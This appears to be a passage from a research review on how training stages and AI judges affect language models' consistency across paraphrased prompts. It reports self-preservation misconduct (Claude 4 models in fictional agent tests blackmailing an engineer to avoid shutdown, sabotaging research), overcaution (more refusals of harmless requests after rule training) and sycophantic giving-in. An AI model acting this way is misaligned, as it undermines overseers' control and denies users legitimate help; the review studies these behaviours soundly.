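Constitutional AI draws its judging principles at random, so a judge's sensitivity to their phrasing acts mostly like random label noise. A judge whose verdicts change with the wording of the user's prompt is a greater concern for consistency across paraphrased prompts, but these three studies did not test this because they kept the material under judgment fixed. The nearest evidence is in reWordBench, where three of the ten reward models were language models that read both answers and named the better one.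 When Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompt and answers, the accuracy of one of these models, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 92% to 82%, so using a language model as the judge does not remove the sensitivity to wording.

Polling a judge under several wordings can make its scores correlate better with human scores. On the UPHELD data set, scores from the default instruction had a correlation of 0.42 with human scores. The correlation rose to 0.63 when Subasic and colleagues used the score that a majority of five wordings agreed on. Part of the gain probably comes from leaving out cases with no majority, which made up about 41% of the cases scored on a scale.

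### Different readings of the same principle

Two judges given identical instructions may disagree about what a principle requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues turned 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open models whether answers in real chat conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

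Five judges who each erred independently 13% of the time would also fail to be unanimous in half of all cases, so that result is less alarming than it sounds. But for two of the rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations, compared with the 94% expected if each model had tossed a coin. One of these rules required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Most chatbot conversations involve neither subject, so a judge has to decide whether an answer that doesn't mention equality breaks the rule. The original principles avoided some of this difficulty because the judge used them to choose the better of two answers.

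He and colleagues borrowed a remedy from law. They told all five models to interpret the rule the same way, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, although only a few of the 12 approaches helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Caputo recommends a different legal tool, a collection of human decisions on particular cases that shows what each principle means.

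The choice of judge determines how the constitution is applied, but these disagreements between models don't create conflicting labels for a developer who uses a single judge. Consistency across paraphrases suffers only if that judge switches between readings, perhaps treating "harm" as physical injury under one wording and including hurt feelings under another. He and colleagues warn that this could happen, but they measured disagreement between models.

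Newer and longer documents have the same difficulty. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One asks whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. The team then asked Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Their kappa was 0.42. If they had found half of the answers compliant, any two of them would have agreed about 71% of the time, close to the 73% for the InstructGPT labellers. (If the verdicts were less evenly split, they would have agreed more often.)

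The evaluators usually disagreed because they interpreted the rules differently. In one case, Gemini accepted an answer that pushed back on the user's request, citing a principle that the model should act like a conscientious employee. Claude objected that the user had only asked for changes to a text they had supplied, which the specification allows. Other cases involved real conflicts between principles, such as assuming good intentions and withholding risky information. On the requests where twelve leading models differed most, the five OpenAI models tested were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the specification. The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday ones, but they suggest that a written set of principles provides the least stability where those principles conflict.

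### Where each source is steadier, and when steadiness misleads

AI judges are probably steadier than people when choosing between two answers. Most of the judges in *JudgeSense* made the same choice under both wordings more than 90% of the time, while people in the memory study repeated their choice only 68% of the time, even without any rewording. This comparison somewhat favors the AI judges, because Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only pairs on which human voters had a clear majority. AI judges also do fairly well on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the evidence supports a claim. On numerical ratings of quality, however, the annotators in the study by Subasic and colleagues were steadier than the models. AI judges also have difficulty with broad or conflicting principles, but there is no comparable figure for people applying the same texts.

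None of this shows that the steadier verdicts are right. In *JudgeSense*, Google's Gemma 4 31B chose the same response under both instructions 99.6% of the time but matched the human majority only 89.2% of the time, so nearly all of its disagreements with people held under both instructions. A judge can also be steady because its instructions have little effect on its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for answers to health questions, which should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

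Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time it read the original policy, and called it safe only after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front. They rightly count this as a failure of stability, but the judge's repeated verdict also seems to have been wrong. More labels would not average out such an error. A chat model that learned it could give the same bad answer to every paraphrase of a request and still get a perfect score for consistency.

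## Experiments that follow one model through its training stages

Developers usually save a copy of a model's parameters, called a *checkpoint*, at the end of each training stage. Researchers can put the same reworded questions to the checkpoints from before and after a stage. Both checkpoints have the same size and pretraining data, so any difference in consistency beyond noise should come from that stage. Isolating a stage's effect is harder when comparing two companies' chat models, because their size, pretraining data and later training can all differ.

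Most developers publish only the finished model, so much of this evidence comes from OLMo and Tülu, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Recent versions start from a pretrained *base* model, then go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO (the only preference training stage) and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct.

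Base models are hard to include because they continue text instead of answering questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) works around this by giving the base model three worked examples before each question. The model can also pick up formatting from these examples, so the researchers ran one version with the lists and bold type left in and another with them removed. The base model still gets a different prompt from the later checkpoints, which may explain some of the measured difference.

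Comparing base models with finished chat models is simpler, but it doesn't separate the effects of the training stages. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models by making small changes to the template around multiple-choice questions, such as turning "Answers" into "ANSWERS". They split the score of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, then measured how much each contribution changed. The contributions changed less in chat models than in base models. The researchers credit supervised fine-tuning, but finished chat models have often had preference training as well. Contributions can also change a great deal without changing the answer, so this measure doesn't show how often answers flip.

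### Mathematics problems in three wordings

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 problems from American mathematics competitions, then sampled 16 answers to every paraphrase at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one of its 16 answers was right.

| Model | Stage | Solved in all three paraphrases | Solved in at least one | Accuracy of a single answer, original wording |
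|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 26% | 53% | 10.5% |
| | Supervised | 58% | 75% | 38.7% |
| | Final | 84% | 89% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 33% | 55% | 12.8% |
| | Supervised | 65% | 81% | 46.5% |
| | Final | 87% | 90% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Base | 5% | 22% | 1.1% |
| | Supervised | 21% | 46% | 7.4% |
| | Final | 20% | 45% | 9.7% |

The final Qwen3 models solved far more problems in all three paraphrases than their supervised versions did, but the final DeepSeekMath model did no better than its supervised version.

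Neither result comes from preference training. The final Qwen3 models learned by *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the last step, the small model writes answers and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to the larger model's. The final DeepSeekMath model did go through reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues describe its reward as a rule-based check of the answer. Whether an answer passes this check doesn't depend on how the problem is worded, whereas a human judge's preference may.

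The last step in the table also compares separately trained models, not one model before and after further training. Li and colleagues trained the supervised checkpoints themselves from the published base models, whereas the final models came from Qwen and DeepSeek and had gone through those companies' own supervised stages. The DeepSeekMath result therefore shows only that a model with reinforcement learning was no steadier than a different model without it. Reinforcement learning might still have made the final model steadier than DeepSeek's own supervised checkpoint.

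A more basic difficulty is that the share of problems solved in all three paraphrases also rises when a model gets better at mathematics. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, however it is worded. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts is 56% for one paraphrase and 18% for all three. If the success rate rises to 20% under every wording, the chance for all three becomes 92%. The model would seem much more consistent, even though wording never affected its success rate.

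As a control, the researchers split 48 answers to the original wording into three batches of 16 and counted the problems solved in all three. This retest baseline rose from stage to stage in the Qwen3 models, as the paraphrase figure did, so at least part of the improvement, and possibly all of it, came from better mathematics rather than less sensitivity to wording. The distinction may not matter much to users, since a model that nearly always gets the right answer will also get it under most paraphrases. But requests for advice or opinions often have no single right answer for training to converge on.

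### Ten wordings of one instruction

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) has a cleaner before-and-after design. Choi fine-tuned each model to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs and the same instruction throughout, and then tested it with ten other wordings of that instruction. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's ranking puts relevant passages in the top ten. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across the ten wordings.

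Choi trained every model with a short instruction and, separately, with a detailed one requiring a passage to do more than share the query's topic. Each figure measured after training is an average over three runs.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After training with the short instruction | After training with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
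| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Sensitivity fell by 54–71% in the two smaller Qwen3 models, and both drops were statistically reliable. The wordings that scored lowest before training improved the most. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.20 when the instruction began "Does the passage answer the query?" and 0.48 with its best wording. After training with the short instruction, it scored 0.48 and 0.54 with those wordings, respectively.

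The largest Qwen3 model was already quite steady, and training with either the short or the detailed instruction didn't reliably change its sensitivity. But the model was reliably more sensitive after training with the detailed instruction than with the short one, in all three runs. A third instruction, which also spelled out the criteria, gave nearly the same result. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but not reliably, and Mistral-7B showed no such pattern.

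This result gives a slight reason to doubt that explicit criteria make a model steadier. In one of the studies described earlier, detailed definitions helped AI labellers agree, but those labellers could see the definitions while judging. Choi's models had a detailed definition during training and then had to work from other instructions, some much shorter. The cause remains uncertain because there were only three training instructions, and they differed in length as well as detail.

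All of these models had already gone through their developers' instruction training, so the experiment shows the effect of additional supervised fine-tuning on one narrow task, not the effect of first turning a base model into an assistant. Sensitivity here is the standard deviation of a score for the whole test, so changes on individual queries can cancel out.

The results also depended on the scoring method. On a second task, matching products to shopping queries, Choi let Qwen3-8B write its label freely, and sensitivity rose after training from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with one instruction and rose to 0.0138 with the other. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so bad formatting can't explain the disagreement. Such small differences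 between checkpoints are probably weak evidence unless two scoring methods agree on them.

### How much each stage narrows the answers

Experiments that do include preference training have mostly measured something else, the variety among repeated answers to a single prompt. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a measure called the *branching factor*:

$$B(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

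Here $x$ is the prompt, $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers in natural-log units. $B$ would be 4 if the model always chose evenly among four possible next tokens, and 1 if it always wrote the same text.

The researchers measured the branching factor of story writing in a family of open checkpoints from the RLHFlow project. It was 4.05 for the base model and 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning. From there, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF) each lowered it further, to 2.17. Because these differences compound with every token, a branching factor of 4.05 is equivalent to about 1.2 million equally likely continuations over ten tokens, compared with about 5,100 for 2.35 and 2,300 for 2.17. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before preference training began. A version of DPO that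 repeatedly collects new comparisons of the model's latest answers kept more of the variety.

The pattern was less clear in OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that each stage's contribution depends on the training recipe and the size of the model.

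*The Alignment Tax* (2026) more firmly attributes the increased similarity of repeated answers to DPO. It follows a Mistral model through supervised fine-tuning to Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO on comparisons judged by GPT-4. The researchers asked each checkpoint 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared many words. All ten answers fell into one group on 0 questions for the base model, 3 (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and 8 (4.0%) after DPO. But these counts are small, and the average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, which suggests that both stages contributed equally.

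Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, take nearly the opposite view. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and measured the average embedding similarity between answers to the same request:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
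| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already much alike after supervised fine-tuning, and nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers at each stage. The researchers describe the later increases as modest. That description fits OLMo better than Tülu, where DPO added about 0.09 to the larger model's score and 0.10 to the smaller one's, when scores were already close to the maximum. The table has no figures for the base models, so it doesn't show how much supervised fine-tuning contributed.

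Fortier and colleagues ran two further experiments to find where this sameness comes from. In the first, they fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples that taught it to write metaphors but included none about time. The model then compared time to a river in more than half of its answers. Adding one training example that used a river increased that share. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model needed about five to seven copies to learn the comparison. In the second experiment, they began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", and the base model chose a river 87% of the time without any fine-tuning.

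They conclude that supervised fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences the model acquired in pretraining. The evidence is good, but it comes from metaphors on five topics. Yang and colleagues support a similar view with a different test. They inserted a few words from a small chat model early in a base model's answer, and this was enough to narrow what followed. If the same holds for advice, the first training stage may matter less for the content of an answer than for which of several existing tendencies the prompt brings out, so wording could still have a large effect.

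### Narrow answers that still depend on the wording

The branching factor and the similarity scores both hold the prompt fixed. They therefore say something about within-prompt variance but nothing about between-paraphrase variance. Entropy splits in the same way. If $X$ is the wording, chosen at random from a set of paraphrases, and $Y$ is the answer, then

$$H(Y) = H(Y\mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The first term on the right is the average unpredictability of the answer given the wording. The second term, the *mutual information*, is how much the wording reveals about the answer. Training can reduce the first term and increase the second.

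In the earlier example of sharpening, training moved one answer's share from 60% to 77% under one wording and from 40% to 23% under the other. The first term falls from 0.97 bits to 0.78, so answers to either wording become more predictable. The second rises from 0.03 bits to 0.22, so the answer depends more on the wording. In the extreme case, a model always says yes to one wording and no to the other, so its answers are fully predictable for each wording but never agree across the two.

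This may help explain a surprising result in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The study asked models about topics such as euthanasia in several paraphrases and found that base models were *more* consistent than their fine-tuned versions. Its measure, a form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers under each wording. For two equally weighted wordings, the standard version of this divergence is the mutual information above. A base model whose probabilities hover near 50% scores as consistent even if its favoured answer changes with every wording. The study also found that base models were about equally consistent on every topic, while fine-tuned models were less consistent on controversial ones, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made the models more decisive.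 However, a real increase in sensitivity to wording could produce the same pattern. The models tested, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families, are now old, and the study did not separate the training stages.

DeepSeekMath is an example of answers becoming less varied without agreeing more often. Across 48 answers to each original problem, the supervised checkpoint gave an average of 28.6 different final answers, and the model with reinforcement learning gave 9.8. The most common answer made up 11.4% of the supervised checkpoint's answers and 10.5% of the reinforcement learning model's. Reinforcement learning seems to have removed many of the rare answers without making the most common one more frequent, and the share of problems solved in all three paraphrases did not change.

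Less variation across wordings is not always an improvement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often models give in when a user disputes an answer, using 17 differently worded challenges. For OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning, the rate of giving in ranged from 12.5% to 97.5% across challenges. After DPO it ranged from 31.6% to 96.7%, and in the final model from 33.0% to 94.5%. The gap between the most and least effective challenges shrank from 85 percentage points to about 62, mainly because the model gave in more often to the challenges it used to resist. A researcher who reported only the gap would have mistaken this increase in sycophancy for greater stability. These challenges are framing changes, since a more forceful objection might deserve a different reply.

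### What preference training adds, and what a test of self-critique would need

Preference training after supervised fine-tuning usually makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, though the size of the effect varies a lot between training recipes. It is still unknown whether it also makes answers to paraphrased prompts agree more often. The mathematics study tested paraphrases but did not include preference training. The studies of branching factor and similarity did include it, but they did not paraphrase their prompts.

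The effect of preference training may well depend on the answers being compared. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) followed four models through their training stages and measured whether their use of a supplied passage depended on features such as how many words it shared with the question. Supervised fine-tuning produced the same sensitivities in all four. DPO then removed them in some cases and strengthened them in others, including the sensitivity to shared words in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction of the change broadly depended on whether the preferred answers in the training data had more or less of the feature than the rejected ones, as the theory of the reward gap would predict. Knowing only that a model was trained with DPO is therefore not enough to tell whether a superficial feature will influence it more or less.

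None of these pipelines has a stage where a model criticises and revises its own answers against principles. Choi's results are still relevant because supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as the first stage of Constitutional AI. They suggest that imitation can reduce sensitivity to wording, at least in small models on a narrow task, but they can't show whether training on revised answers does this better than training on ordinary ones. The last step of Qwen3's training resembles AI feedback because one language model guides another's answers, but the guide is larger and uses no written principles.

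Published checkpoints from successive stages of Constitutional AI would show only the effect of adding self-critique to the earlier training. Comparing self-critique with preference training requires two branches from one checkpoint, as in the RLHFlow models, where DPO and PPO both follow the same supervised stage. Using the same prompts, one branch would train on answers revised against principles and the other on human comparisons. A third branch, trained on the unrevised answers, would show how much of any gain came from additional fine-tuning alone.

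## Experiments with training on principles and self-judgment

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained copies of one base model, some with self-critique and others with preference training, and then compared their answers to paraphrased prompts. Bai and colleagues came closest in 2022, when they compared Constitutional AI with RLHF, but they measured harmlessness and helpfulness, not consistency. Later researchers have tested some kinds of consistency, but without training a comparison model on human preferences. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used written principles to give chat models lasting personalities. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on its own verdicts about moral arguments. *Self-CTRL* and the work on Claude by Kutasov and colleagues, both mentioned earlier, are also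 relevant.

| Experiment | Compared with | What changed in the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | RLHF with human judges | Nothing systematic, since every conversation was different |
| Training Claude on advice and principles | The starting model and other training data | New kinds of situation, and the name of the AI |
| Matching behaviour to stated rules | The starting model, and self-judged training that scores rules and answers separately | New requests and new categories of request |
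| Character training | System prompts, activation steering and DPO alone | An added instruction to drop the character, or an earlier reply without it |
| Self-judged moral arguments | The starting model, with and without examples in the prompt | The order of the options, and which party to a dispute tells the story |

None of these experiments tested paraphrases.

### Harmlessness, helpfulness and evasive answers

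Bai and colleagues had crowd workers hold open-ended conversations in which two models replied at each turn and the worker chose the better reply. They calculated Elo scores from 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. A model with a 100-point lead in Elo score has its replies chosen about 64% of the time. The natural comparison for Constitutional AI is the RLHF model trained on human judgments of both qualities.

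After self-critique and fine-tuning on the revised answers, the constitutional model was both less helpful and more harmful than the RLHF model. It became less harmful than the RLHF model only after reinforcement learning guided by AI-judged comparisons. The best-known result in favour of Constitutional AI is therefore largely about replacing human judges with an AI judge, although self-critique had already improved the model used to start that stage.

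The two models also declined requests differently. The RLHF model often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", while the constitutional model was almost never evasive and usually explained its objection. But the comparison favored the constitutional model, because the workers who rated the finished models had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The RLHF model was trained on human judgments from Anthropic's earlier project, before workers had that instruction. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why its harmlessness score fell late in training. When they had a language model trained on human ratings estimate harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, both models kept getting less harmful.

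Evasiveness would complicate a paraphrase test. Suppose an RLHF model answers five wordings of the question about the neighbour's wifi with the same canned sentence, while a constitutional model refuses five times but mentions privacy in one answer, the law in another and the neighbour's password in a third. Both have a flip rate of zero, but embedding similarity would rate the RLHF model as more consistent. A model that engages with a request also has more chances to reveal something harmful under one wording. It isn't obvious which of the 2022 models would have had the lower flip rate on decisions.

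For the harmfulness scale, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each of 64 prompts, enough to estimate within-prompt variance precisely. That would have addressed part of the consistency question, but they averaged the scores because they wanted to know how harmful the models were overall.

### Carrying principles into new situations

Some experiments test whether models apply the principles they were trained on to new situations. These experiments are relevant to the argument that models also apply the reasons they learn from principles when a prompt is reworded, but the situations differ in much more than wording.

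In fictional scenarios where Claude 4 models worked as agents with access to a company's email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To try to fix this, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Rate of misconduct |
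|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, from answers written under instructions to reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, not rewritten | 19% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |

The model behaved well in every training example about similar scenarios, so something other than its decisions in those examples must explain the fall in misconduct from 15% to 3%. To get the better answers, the researchers added a system prompt (a developer's instruction placed before the conversation) about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, then removed it before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethical problem openly, while the ordinary ones often ignored the chance to misbehave. This comparison is close to an experiment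 the theory suggests, in which researchers add reasons to the training answers without changing the decisions. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured average misconduct, not how much it varied between wordings.

The researchers also tried choosing training answers with the preference model that Anthropic uses for RLHF. This worked even less well than the filter behind the 15% figure, a language model told to exclude misconduct. The test was their closest comparison of human preferences with principles, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in general, because the preference model only selected among existing answers and they think it was poorly calibrated for such scenarios.

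Training on advice generalized best. In that data, Claude advises users who face dilemmas, whereas in the tests Claude itself faces the dilemma and can act. Training on about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on near-copies had helped much less.

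Nearly all the benefit depended on the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer while looking at the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, even though the prompt for the first drafts encouraged answers in line with the constitution. This is some of the best evidence that revising answers against principles can improve what a model learns. But the comparison does not include answers rewritten without the constitution, so the gain might come partly from having a second draft.

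What would this mean for paraphrases? If misconduct has an average probability of $\bar p$ across wordings, the variance formula from the section on measurement implies

$$\text{between-paraphrase variance}\;\le\;\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

The limit is about 0.17 when $\bar p$ is 22% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. Training that nearly eliminates a behaviour must also nearly eliminate the effect of wording on it, at least for prompts like those in the test. Preference training that brought misconduct down to 1% would do the same. No such limit applies to a question like the one about ibuprofen, where a model might reasonably give either of two answers.

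Lindsey (2026) sounds less hopeful about alignment training than some other Anthropic researchers, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly. Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out research plans and doesn't report an experiment on this point. Lindsey's view fits the poor results from near-copies of the test, and the success of the advice data may be an exception found only after much searching.

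### Training a model to follow the rules it states

A stated rule could in principle tie different wordings together. Suppose a model has one rule about when to refuse a certain kind of request, and under each wording its decision matches that rule with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Two wordings can get different decisions only if one of the decisions breaks the rule, so

$$P(\text{different decisions})\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

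If a model has a 5% chance of breaking its stated rule each time it answers, its decisions on two paraphrases of a prompt would differ at most 10% of the time. This assumes that the rule is precise enough to settle the case and that the model states the same rule whenever asked.

*Self-CTRL* describes training intended to make a model's stated rules and behaviour match. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as requests that elicit hate speech. Separately, they sampled its answer to a request from that category, and AI jurors scored whether the answer followed the rule. They could then train the model to change its rules, its behaviour or both.

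A simpler experiment with coins shows how this works. The model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own hidden bias. For half of the coins it also learned to state the bias, and for the other half it saw only flips. The researchers then rewarded stated biases that fitted the model's own flips. If the model says that a coin lands heads with probability $p$, and its own sequence has $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the reward is

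$$h\log p+(n-h)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest when $p=h/n$. The model can therefore earn the most by reporting what it actually does, and nobody has to supply the true bias. After this training on 40 coins, the stated biases of ten other coins matched the model's flips with an $R^2$ of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A model that had learned the true biases of the 40 coins directly scored 0.62 on the same ten. Ten coins is a small sample, but the skill evidently extended beyond the training examples.

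The refusal experiment used 756 requests. The researchers held out two whole categories, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, and two principles from the remaining categories. The jurors' scores rose on all of this held-out material and on new requests of familiar kinds.

Jurors may be generous to vague rules, so a harder test is whether a rule helps an outsider predict the model's behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, once with the model's stated rule and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the rule delivered:

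$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule}-\text{accuracy without it}}{1-\text{accuracy without it}}$$

If Gemini were right 60% of the time without the rule, a gain of 0.81 would raise that to about 92%.

| Training | Gain in predicting refusals | Successful attacks on the HarmBench safety test |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 15% |
| Change the rules to fit behaviour | 0.81 | Less than 15% |
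| Change behaviour to fit the rules | −0.29 | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% |

The version that changes the model's behaviour to fit its rules most resembles constitutional training. It made the model much safer, but the model's stated rules then made predictions of its refusals less accurate. The rules had stayed vague, so a Llama juror and Gemini could interpret them differently. A model can therefore convince a judge that it follows its principles even if others can't use those principles to predict its behaviour.

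In the comparison run closest to Constitutional AI, a language model rewarded good answers without seeing a stated rule. The researchers then had Gemini write new requests that the model should refuse according to its stated rules. The starting model refused 36% of them. Training the behaviour to fit the rules raised this to 62%, and the run without stated rules did slightly better. Training the rules to fit the behaviour gave 92%. On this test, showing the judge an explicit rule worked no better than letting it rely on its own idea of good behaviour.

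Some of the improvement in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 1% to 10% of 300 everyday requests when the researchers trained behaviour. They call this a small shift, but it would be quite noticeable to users, and a model that refuses more readily may also appear more consistent on harmful requests. *Self-CTRL* has no branch trained on human preferences. The researchers used one fixed wording to ask for the rules and did not reword the requests, so the bound of $2\varepsilon$ remains untested.

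### Holding a character against cues in the prompt

A model may follow a principle only when the prompt puts it in the right character. When Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often than it did as "Claude", even though the facts and the right course of action were the same. The researchers think that under another name the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

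The researchers found a related gap after training models on synthetic documents about the constitution. The models answered questions about "what you think" differently from questions about "what Claude thinks", though these are nearly paraphrases for a model that is supposed to be Claude. The gap remained when the researchers added high-quality conversations in line with the constitution, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5. Training on principles can evidently lead a model to associate them with the name "Claude" without fully adopting them as its own.

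Maiya and colleagues tested more systematically how well a trained character persists despite such cues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One, called "flourishing", was developed from the principle "do what's best for humanity", which Anthropic had tested earlier.

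The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with access to the constitution, and the smaller model answered them without it. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers. No person or model judged individual pairs, because the answer written with the constitution was always the preferred one. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote 10,000 texts about its own character, such as an encyclopaedia entry, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. It was then trained on this material with supervised fine-tuning.

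To test the result, the researchers added eight versions of an instruction to abandon any role-play and answer naturally to 500 new prompts. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from each answer. Personas created only by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activations while it writes, held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average, and training with both stages did better than DPO alone.

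A further test began with an ordinary reply from the original model, after which the user wrote "Tell me more" and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which reaches 1 when every classification is right, shows how often the persona came through:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then self-generated texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

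Adding self-generated material to a form of preference training produced a clear gain, but it is less clear that introspection caused it. The second stage also added training on the same persona and included long conversations, which could help on a two-turn test. Fine-tuning a branch on the same amount of ordinary in-character dialogue would separate these explanations. The comparisons used for DPO came from a constitution and a language model, so none of the baselines is RLHF.

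Character is also mostly about how a model answers. Maiya and colleagues show five personas responding to a question about where to buy steroids. All five decline, one with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another with imagery of rivers carving stone. A classifier could recognise the sarcastic persona under every wording of the ibuprofen question even if the persona's advice changed each time.

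Training also strengthened the models' preferences for and against particular traits. The researchers had each model secretly choose one of two traits to display, repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits, and calculated an Elo score for each trait. The scores spread out after training, which means the preferences had become stronger. With the loving persona, the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. A shared constitution can therefore make different models more alike in character, though people who use only one model would not see this kind of consistency.

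A model with a steady character is not necessarily accurate, either. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The paper describes only the malicious persona as having notably reduced capabilities, but drops of about seven points, with standard errors of 1.2, seem large enough to mention.

### A model that judged its own moral arguments

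De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of self-judgment. They asked whether a model that learns to argue well about moral dilemmas also learns to judge them well. Gemma-4 4B served as both writer and judge, and its judging changed as training changed its parameters.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted them and translated the conflicting duties into logic, and a solver checked that the two duties could each be met alone but not together. The researchers posed each of the remaining 156 dilemmas from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, making 780 prompts.

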